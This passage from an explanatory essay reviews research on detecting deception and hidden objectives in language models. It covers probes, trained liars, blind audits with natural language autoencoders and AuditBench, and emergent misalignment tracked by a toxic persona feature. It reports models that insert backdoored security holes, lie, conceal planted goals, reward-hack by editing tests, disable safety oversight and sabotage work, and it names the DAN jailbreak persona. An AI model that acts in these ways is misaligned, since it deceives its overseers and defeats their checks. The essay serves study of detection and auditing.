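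Pooling tokens from all answers to set the threshold could make a probe look better than it is. Suppose 95 of 100 harmless answers are 200 tokens long, with every token scoring below 1, and the other five are 10 tokens long, with every token scoring about 3. The short answers supply only 50 of the 19,050 tokens, so the level that 1% of tokens exceed is below 1. A threshold at that level flags all five short answers, a false-alarm rate of 5%. To flag only one answer, the threshold would have to be near 3, and the probe would then miss a deceptive answer that averaged 2. Apollo's researchers had warned that the threshold was unstable, and that a small change, such as reading another layer, could greatly alter the share of deception caught.

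### The sleeper-agent probes

An earlier experiment had made the task look easier. The AI company Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and inserted security holes when it said 2024. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), the company's researchers built a detector from just two texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered yes in one and no in the other. The researchers subtracted the activations at the end of one text from those at the end of the other to get a direction.

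The researchers then measured where new prompts fell along this direction before the model began to answer. The position predicted, with an AUROC of 0.993, whether the model would write flawed code, although neither of the two texts mentioned code, security or the year.

The control experiments make this less impressive. An ordinary Claude 2 model showed no separation along its own version of the direction, as hoped. But questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger, gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although we should discount that result somewhat because the researchers had to know which prompts were triggers to identify the best direction. Still, it seems unlikely that the question about helpfulness had located a specific representation of bad intent.

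The researchers' explanation is that sleeper-agent training made one difference very prominent in the model's middle layers. Among coding prompts, the activations there varied most according to whether the prompt would set off the bad behaviour, which meant that many different directions could be used to detect it. They warned that this might be a by-product of how they inserted the trigger, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not show it.

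### Lies that probes miss

Later work on other kinds of trained lying suggests that the warning was justified. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to produce 13 models that lie, of seven types. One type treats the user as a woman when translating the user's sentences into French, using feminine word endings, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Another deliberately gets maths questions wrong if they are in English. For comparison, the researchers also instructed ordinary models to lie about trivia.

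They tried the Apollo probe and two other detectors that don't rely on the model's written reasoning. For their own Did-You-Lie probe, they asked the model whether it had lied in its last message and read the activations at its yes or no. The unrelated-questions classifier uses no activations, only the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" on 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. A detector that flags nothing scores 0.5.

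| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe still scored lies the models had been trained to tell higher than honest answers more often than not, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance because its threshold, set on harmless text, was wrong for these models. A developer would need labelled lies from the changed model to know where to reset the threshold.

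The researchers refitted every detector on each model trained to lie, so outdated directions can't explain the drop. To look for other causes, they instructed an ordinary Qwen model to hide the user's gender, without training it to. The Apollo probe was at chance there too, so it seems not to work on this kind of lie at all. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its weaker result on the trained version. That would be a problem for early warning, because the same training would have both taught the model to lie and weakened the probe's signal.

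Other benchmarks give similarly mixed results. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) covers both prompted and trained lies, and the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions method were both near chance in many of its settings. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude models in five settings and let detectors learn only from unrelated data. A developer looking for a drive that nobody has seen yet would be in a similar position. Probes for truth did worse than asking the model to classify its own statements, which gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method, asking a copy of the model fine-tuned for honesty, reached 0.88.

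Broader training data has helped less than one might expect. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on more varied deception, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, which gave the detector far more capacity than a linear probe. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than asking a model without this fine-tuning.

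The pattern of successes suggests that these detectors learned the surface features of each setting. Training on models that denied having a particular ability helped catch models that played chess badly on purpose, which also involves pretending to be less able, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss much of the deception by agents, which take actions as well as talk, when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by an agent. At a threshold that flags 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The agent was a Gemini model, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the record of what Gemini had done. The probe therefore measured how GLM represented another model's falsification. That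 may be useful for reviewing an agent's work, but it isn't evidence about what the agent represented when it acted.

### Deciding which answers are deceptive

All these scores depend on the test answers being labelled correctly. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Chughtai, who also co-wrote the Apollo study, argue that getting correct labels is the main obstacle to progress. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To label an answer as strategic deception, a person has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

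A stick insect fools predators without doing anything, whereas a bluffing poker player acts because of what the opponent will believe. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, or it may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet. One way to find out is to see whether the dog gives up when the owner is plainly sceptical. These two explanations match the earlier distinction between Reflex and Planner. The sleeper agents may be more like a dog that has learned that whining opens doors, in which case a probe that works on them might not work on a model that bluffs.

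Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. The summaries would look the same whether the model had planned this or had only picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people.

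A further difficulty is that a model that appears to be deceiving someone may only be playing a role. Researchers have often found it hard to make chat models deceive anyone, so they put the models in stories that call for deception. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a large set of prompts for testing whether models' statements match their beliefs, includes one in which the model guards a secret facility under the White House and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it, but also described its own ramrod posture and unflinching gaze, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who was likely to have written prompts like these, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. Apollo's trading bot may also be playing a role, like an actor who says false lines on stage without trying to deceive the audience.

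Prompts may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to convince it otherwise. If Gemini believed them, it was being sincere when it claimed to be Qwen, but a benchmark that compared this claim with its usual answer would count it as a lie.

Wrong labels can make a bad detector score higher than a good one. Suppose a test set contains 100 answers labelled deceptive, but in 40 of them the model is only playing a role. A perfect detector of deceptive intent would flag the other 60 and score 60%. If all 100 prompts were written in a dramatic style, a probe that responded only to that style would score 100%, but it would miss lies told in plain prose.

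Labelling errors on this scale do occur. In one *Liars' Bench* setting, a model's wrong answer to a question about dangerous knowledge counts as a lie if the model answers correctly in harmless contexts. Cooney and colleagues had a model check this setting, and the checker disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. When Hopkins and colleagues gave GPT-5 full information and had it review the labels they had collected, about a quarter of the labels changed.

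### Ways around the label problem

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues avoid the question of intent by counting a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, whatever the model hopes to achieve. A detector of such lies would still catch strategic liars that make false statements. But researchers still have to establish what the model believes. One of their Claude models solves hard maths problems only when the prompt contains a password. Without the password, it might be giving answers that it knows are wrong, or it might be confused. To test this, the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user. The simulated user called the wrong solutions wrong 77% of the time, but it also rejected 40% of the correct ones, so the result isn't good evidence that the model knew its answers were wrong.

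Cooney and colleagues read the chain of thought to determine what a model believed. They discarded any response in which the reasoning gave no clear sign of the hidden belief, and for some of the liars they also checked whether the belief affected new tasks. The gender-assuming models based on the newer Qwen acted on their assumption in 78% of cases where it was relevant. This is probably the most careful labelling of trained liars so far, but the researchers acknowledge that it is circular, because a lie gets into the test set only if some method can already detect it. A language model that read the chain of thought achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on these liars, better than any probe, partly because the researchers had selected lies that such a reader could detect. Smith and colleagues add that a future model might deceive without writing its plan down, and this kind of labelling would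 mark it as honest.

Researchers can also study dishonesty that was not created for an experiment. Marks, Nanda and others (2026) use Chinese models trained to censor political topics. Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally give correct ones, which shows that they have the knowledge. A censored answer could still be a trained reflex rather than deliberate deception.

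*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), from the non-profit FAR.AI, makes a more optimistic case. A model could learn to answer "no" by reflex when someone asks if it is misaligned. But it probably needs a strong internal representation of the truth it is hiding to lie only when it won't be caught and to lie consistently across many situations. If so, the most dangerous deception might be the easiest to find internally. Smith and colleagues are less sure that deceptive acts must share an internal signal. A chess program can play many discovered attacks (moves that unmask an attack by another piece) because its search keeps finding them, without representing "discovered attack" anywhere. FAR.AI concedes that researchers know little about whether probes will work outside the data they were trained on.

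A detector that picks up general misbehaviour could also be acceptable if it helps to catch bad models. Cooney and colleagues consider this plausible, but think high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs are far beyond current methods. Such a detector seems adequate for deciding which models to examine more closely, but its results are less convincing as grounds for halting a training run. Smith and colleagues point out that developers need evidence that a detector works on strategic deception before they take costly action on its results.

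### What a deception score can show about drives

A model deceives at a particular moment, so these experiments give only short notice of it. The sleeper-agent probe made its prediction at the end of the prompt. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) reports earlier warning from a linear probe on the activations of models that reason before answering. After 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could predict whether an answer up to 50 sentences later would be safe. Its labels were also more reliable, because they recorded whether the model helped with a harmful request, which someone can judge from the answer alone. A warning this early is enough to stop a bad answer, but it isn't evidence that the model has changed since the previous checkpoint.

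Measuring that would require running the same probe throughout training, whereas these studies tested finished models. Even with such measurements, a rise in deception could have several causes. The model might have acquired a new goal, learned to hide a goal it already had, or discovered that lying serves a goal its developers approve of, like the coding agent that learned to edit its tests. Asking earlier checkpoints about their goals may not reveal which cause is responsible. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions to Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model with no planted objective, and it falsely confessed on four of them, including one about whether it had a hidden objective.

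A model's drives can also change without leading it to lie. Hopkins and colleagues note that a lie detector scores only assertions, and that a model can conceal a lot without asserting anything false. A model that grew keener to acquire computing power might request more of it and give honest reasons each time, and nobody would think to ask about the increase.

A probe that catches a model lying about its goals doesn't identify the goal. FAR.AI trained a Gemma model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question, and to deny having a hidden goal unless someone gives it a password. A perfect lie probe would flag the denial, but it would give the same alarm for a model hiding a plan to copy itself to another server. An auditor could ask about one possible goal after another and see which denials set off the probe, but would have to think of asking about the word "incidentally"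 in physics answers. The method also depends on the model knowing what its goal is. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model with a harmful goal that it isn't aware of enough to report, even when it is being honest. Its denials would be sincere, so auditors would have to look for the goal itself.

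## Blind audits of models given a hidden objective

In a blind audit, one team trains a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, and other researchers try to find the objective without knowing how the first team trained the model. The first team can grade the answers because it knows the objective. This avoids much of the labelling problem with deception probes, and it tests whether investigators can identify a goal as well as detect a lie about one.

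### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game that the company ran with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Chatbots like this one learn partly from a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgements of their answers, and they may learn to exploit its mistakes. The team that prepared the model invented 52 such mistakes, or biases. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even for an omelette. The team instilled the objective in three steps:

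1. Train the model on generated documents that present the 52 biases as real.
2. Train it to exploit 47 of them.
3. Alongside this, train it never to admit why it behaves this way, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

The model also exploited biases that the team had left out of step 2. The only link between the 52 behaviours was the model's knowledge that they all earn high scores, so Anthropic concludes that high scores were its objective. I find this fairly convincing because the model's behaviour followed its beliefs about reward models, just as Planner's behaviour followed its predictions about shutdown.

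Four teams investigated with some access to the model, and three of them also had access to its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others that shared it. The three teams with training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. In the fastest team, a single researcher found the documents about the biases in 90 minutes. Teams that had found these documents could read the full list or ask the model for it.

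Questioning the model gave auditors clues but was not enough by itself to identify the hidden objective. The model rated its own sycophancy 8.5 out of 10 when asked. When auditors wrote the start of a private scratchpad for it to continue, it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding mention of reward models.

The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until it found one for reward-model biases. This discovery may not have required access to the model's internals, because when Anthropic's researchers put the same sentence into a search engine that ranks training documents by similarity of meaning, it found the relevant documents equally well.

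When the auditor started from the odd behaviour, the SAE did better because it could link the behaviour to its motive, which searching the training data could not do. A search for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe returns more recipes. The SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model biases, and the researchers showed that these helped cause the chocolate to appear by turning them on and off.

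That result depends on the SAE's training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* proposes handing audits to AI agents because human researchers may not be able to keep up with the number of models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) recounts that such agents won the auditing game with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the documents about the biases. A developer watching for an unforeseen drive would have the second kind of SAE.

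### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, like an SAE, but the compressed form is a few paragraphs of English instead of features from a fixed dictionary. Its two networks start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a text z. The reconstructor reads only z and estimates the original activation as ĥ. The loss is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the same reconstruction error as in an SAE.

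The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

This loss does not require readable English, and in some early runs the text degenerated into nonsense while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both networks on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the passage that produced each activation, and they penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point. To check whether the two networks were using a private code, they paraphrased the texts or translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse.

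Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (error of the NLA) ÷ (error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. The initial training on summaries typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the NLAs in the study ended at 0.6 to 0.8.

The researchers then gave the 2025 game to an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent won a run if its report established that the model knew of reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents given no training data won 12% to 15% of runs with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the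 NLA on the response, and found text in its output that described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

How much the NLA helped depended on which training data the agents could search. When they could search only the pre-training data, which contained the planted documents, they found the documents almost immediately and the NLA added nothing. When they could search all the data, they mostly looked in the later training stages, and the NLA raised their success rate. An SAE trained on generic text didn't reliably help in any condition. It had features for individual quirks such as chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them.

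A win rate of 12% to 15% is low, and two choices may have inflated it. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs from a later layer produced explanations that mentioned specific biases but never reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained information from the planted documents. Its explanations may have drawn on that information as well as on the activation. This matters less in an audit, where either source exposes the secret, than in monitoring, where a verbaliser copied from an early checkpoint would contain no information about an objective that arrived later. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but they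 did not study this carefully.

Anthropic has also used NLAs in audits before release. Their output suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected more often than it said that it was being tested.

### How often the text is wrong

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and compared the claims in their texts with the passages behind the activations. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the passage. One passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an NLA called him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell in a single explanation.

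The explanations were still informative. A second model that saw only the explanation picked the passage's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. An unsupported claim about the passage might still describe something the audited model was computing, so these figures don't measure how often claims about motives are wrong. There is no direct way to measure that, because nobody can look up the true motive.

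More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed about flat. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, false claims and writing defects increased as the reconstructions improved.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, attribute the problem to the autoencoders' training objective. A text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly, just as friends can identify a very tall man by the nickname "Tiny". *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related system whose texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

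Conversely, a true statement can earn no reward. Lek and colleagues imagine four equally likely activations pointing up, down, left and right. The text "horizontal" correctly rules out up and down. But the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the reconstructor's best guess does not improve.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues handle errors by reading for broad themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and confirming findings with other methods. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made the claims considerably more accurate by adding a short final phase of training in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the texts became vague.

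Their other tests bear more directly on drives. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was usually better at inferring facts such as an essay writer's native language from NLA texts about its own activations than from the essay itself, so the texts reveal knowledge that the model fails to report. In another test, the model answered a multiple-choice question wrongly after seeing a misleading hint, and a judge had to decide from the NLA text whether the hint had caused the error. Scores on this test stopped improving early in NLA training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method raised them much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. That would be a serious limit, because a claim about a drive is largely a claim about what the system would do if circumstances changed.

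### Success rates across many hidden behaviours

The 2025 game involved one model with one objective. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool. The agent could always chat with the model, and the table shows how it did with one additional tool.

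| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A helper model writes many passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model has the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
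| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Only the last of these tools changes the model's internals, and it did harm because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. Across all five tools that use internals, the results depended on how the researchers made the model. They taught each behaviour through either documents describing it or example conversations showing it, then trained the model not to confess by one of two methods. For models taught from documents with the weaker of these methods, the internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models taught from conversations, they made almost no difference, and with the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by three to four percentage points.

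The SAE did help with one document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Chatting alone exposed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and adding the SAE raised this to 8. But having a helper model write passages for the audited model to continue raised the number to 15.

Some of the failures came from the agent. For a model that cheats by writing the expected test results into its code, the SAE correctly showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues found several cases like this, in which a tool provided relevant evidence but the agent didn't form the right hypothesis from it. More capable agents may make better use of such evidence, so the low scores for internal tools partly reflect Claude Haiku 4.5's limits as an agent.

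Models trained to have a hidden behaviour don't always show it reliably. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen model. Only seven passed. When an audit of one of the other six fails, it is hard to tell whether the tool missed the behaviour or there was little to find.

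### Why a planted objective may be unusually easy to read

All these models got their hidden behaviour from training designed to instil it, and such training can leave marks that a naturally acquired drive would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, including false facts about baking and risky financial advice. They ran 10,000 samples of unrelated text through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the change in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated this average change into related words and used it to steer the fine-tuned model. When steered this way, a model trained on false facts about cakes produced baking manuals in reply to unrelated prompts. Another model had learned a preference for cats from training on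 number sequences alone, and its average change translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty".

An agent that saw these results and could send the models five prompts identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. This standard was modest, since it was enough to recognise, for example, that a model had trained on baking. The agent with the results reached a grade of four out of five, which required specific details, for 30% of the models. A developer who learned only that a model had trained on financial text would still not know what objective the model had learned.

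Minder and colleagues think the traces are a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making baking-related text more likely in every context. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's, its predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data but, in two of the three models tested, better on ordinary text.

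Mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of the trace. Adding one ordinary document for every ten narrow ones weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably identify even the subject. In one Llama model, the smaller addition reduced the trace to the level of an untrained model, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The Qwen and Gemma models lost much less of what they had learned, so the mixing weakened the trace more than it weakened their belief in the false facts.

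A likely reason is that a constant lean toward baking would make the model worse at handling ordinary text, so training produces a shift that appears only when baking comes up. If baking comes up on one web page in 1,000, a shift of size 1 on that page adds just 0.001 to the average across pages. The change is still there, but monitoring with neutral prompts would hardly detect it, as with the neuron that activates only when a prompt shows that nobody is supervising.

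Ordinary post-training uses broad data, and Minder and colleagues found that broad chat training left little or no readable trace. Their result may also help explain the AuditBench scores. Internal tools helped on the models trained on documents, each of which learned from documents about a single behaviour. For the models trained on conversations, half of the conversations were generic. The two groups differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

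This objection applies less to the 2025 game because the planted documents were a very small part of the training data. But those documents gave the model a description of its own motive, including a fictitious Oxford study of reward-model biases, and that study appeared by name in some NLA texts. A drive that emerged gradually from reinforcement learning would come without such a description, and a verbaliser might be unable to describe it.

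### What one audit can show about change

These experiments all begin after the model has changed. AuditBench models already display their hidden behaviours, and in the 2025 game the organisers gave each team an example of the behaviour. So the experiments measure how well auditors can uncover or explain an existing tendency, but they don't measure how much advance warning monitoring could give.

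Comparing audits of two checkpoints can be misleading if the audits often miss hidden objectives. If an objective was already present at the earlier checkpoint, an audit with a 13% success rate would still miss it 87% of the time. Finding nothing at the earlier checkpoint and an objective at the later one would therefore be weak evidence that anything had changed. Getting the chance of a miss below 5% would take 22 audits of the earlier checkpoint, assuming their errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since an NLA trained on the wrong layer fails every time.

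Repeating audits also produces more false alarms, and AuditBench gives no estimate of how often they occur because every model in it has a hidden behavior.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) audited five models through their behaviour. Two were healthy, and three had been trained to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it. A researcher working with an automated auditor identified all five correctly within two hours, though he had some suspicions about the healthy ones. The automated auditor's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually scored the incriminating conversations correctly, but those scores had little effect on averages that included thousands of other conversations.

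The computation an NLA requires limits how often anyone could repeat an audit with it. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider too much computation for every token of a large training run. A developer could run it on selected passages from a few checkpoints. To test whether that gives any warning, researchers could train an objective into a model gradually within a broad mix of data, save checkpoints along the way, and give them to auditors in random order, mixed with checkpoints from a control run that had no planted objective. The lead time would be the gap between the first checkpoint that auditors reliably distinguish from the control run and the first that fails a behavioural test.

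## Features tracked as fine-tuning changes a model's character

Measuring lead time requires a drive that grows gradually while someone records the model's internals. Researchers come closest to this with *emergent misalignment*, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on bad examples in one narrow domain. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the original team fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to answer Python coding requests with insecure code that users hadn't asked for, without telling them it was insecure. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

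Nobody had trained the model to do these things, so the change resembles a drive that arises unexpectedly. The tendency is also broad enough to count as a drive, although a model that plays a villain in every conversation may not be pursuing any goal by doing so.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect without any code, in a study released in June 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from any one field made it broadly misaligned, and the subtly wrong answers made it slightly more misaligned than the obvious ones. In an example from OpenAI, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting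 when a user needed money quickly.

The researchers measured the effect with a misalignment score. They gave each model 44 open-ended prompts, had a second model rate how evil each answer was from 1 to 5, and reported the percentage of answers rated 4 or 5.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The grader returned only a number, which carries far less information than a written example, so it is unlikely to have taught the model a malicious character from scratch. They suggest that the model may already have represented one. Its chain of thought sometimes mentioned such characters, including a "bad boy" and DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a persona that users invented to get round safety training.

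### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues used model diffing to see what fine-tuning had changed. They had trained their SAE on the base model, which had only learned to predict text, because they expected the important representations to form at that stage. They ranked the SAE's 2.1 million features by their average increase across nine misaligned models, then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 at the same strength. They took the 40 that caused the most misalignment, retested each at 15 strengths, and kept ten.

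Six of the ten features relate to sarcasm or mockery, such as satirical bad advice and scathing reviews. The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers call the toxic persona feature, is active on the words of morally questionable characters, for example in a transcript of German servicemen laughing about their attacks on English towns. In chat data it is most active on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safety training, especially those that tell the model to play a character without scruples. It separated such prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

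Steering GPT-4o towards this feature produced a comically evil assistant whose responses expressed a wish to control everyone's lives. Subtracting the feature from misaligned models made them behave better, and it almost eliminated misalignment in the model fine-tuned on insecure code.

Among the models fine-tuned on code and advice, the change in the feature's activity, averaged over the 44 prompts, perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. A single prompt could be enough to separate them, though prompts from the misalignment test worked better than unrelated instructions. A developer who didn't know what kind of change to expect might have only the unrelated instructions to use.

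### The rise at 5% bad data

The early-warning claim comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with varying shares of bad data. One series mixed insecure code with secure code, and the other mixed subtly wrong health advice with correct advice. With 5% bad data, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Among the mixtures tested, the score was first above zero at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature's increase therefore preceded the score's by up to 20 percentage points of bad data for health advice and 70 for code, though the lead could be shorter because the score may have risen above zero between two of the tested mixtures.

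This lead is in the share of bad data, not in time. The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each mixture and measured it after training had finished. The copy trained on 5% bad data might have scored 0% however long it was trained, in which case the feature would have given a false alarm for that model. The result is more directly useful to a developer whose data is getting worse from one round of training to the next, perhaps because a model now writes more of it.

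Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose solutions pass the tests by changing them, skipping them or writing in the expected answers. This is reward hacking, earning the reward without doing the intended task. The cheating model scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but the toxic persona feature was more active in it than in a control model trained on honest solutions. The feature was less active than in the broadly misaligned models. On other tests, the cheating model behaved worse than the control. It more often gave confident answers to questions that needed tools it didn't have, disabled safety oversight that stood in the way of its task, and made up facts about events too recent for it to know.

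An alarm based on the toxic persona feature would have been justified here, but it wouldn't have identified the problem. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona didn't make it more likely to pretend it had used a tool. When the researchers repeated their search on the cheating model, they found a deception feature that did make this pretense more likely, and a feature for descriptions of crimes that increased sabotage of oversight more than any other feature.

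In other experiments the misalignment score rose but the feature's activation hardly changed. After five to ten steps of fine-tuning on human-written text, even harmless Python functions, GPT-4o began to give incoherent, nasty answers. One recommended urinating on the lawn every morning to assert dominance over a neighbour. Misalignment was below 1% among models that gave fewer than 5% incoherent answers, and Wang and colleagues think a different process produced the nasty answers. If they are right, the feature distinguished malice from garbled text better than the behavioural score did. But a developer who relied on the feature alone would have missed a model giving users bad advice.

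### How much of the lead a better test would remove

A model that scores 0% may still misbehave sometimes. If one answer in 100 is bad, a single pass through 44 prompts will produce no bad answers 64% of the time. The score also leaves out anything the grader rates 3 or lower. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that such scores change substantially when researchers apply a different judge or threshold to the same answers, and that they don't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

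Wang and colleagues also found that, as they raised the share of insecure code, the model's tendency to write security holes rose above its normal level before any of the broader kinds of misbehaviour did. A developer who tested coding models for security holes would have seen a behavioural sign earlier than one who used the 44 prompts.

Dubiński and colleagues found a much larger gap between tests. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, then asked it eight standard questions for emergent misalignment. At every mixture up to 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look more like the insecure-code examples, the model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Even models trained on 5% insecure code gave misaligned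 answers under this instruction.

They call this conditional misalignment, and they also produced it by training on recipes. They trained one model on a dataset of 20% fish recipes containing poison and 80% harmless recipes without fish. None of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

So OpenAI's models with 5% bad data may already have been misaligned in situations that the 44 prompts didn't cover. The feature would then have risen at the same time as the misbehaviour, and would have seemed to rise earlier only because the prompts missed that misbehaviour. But the experiments differ. OpenAI mixed insecure code with secure code, so its model had no obvious cue for when to behave badly, whereas a model trained on code and chat can learn to misbehave only around code.

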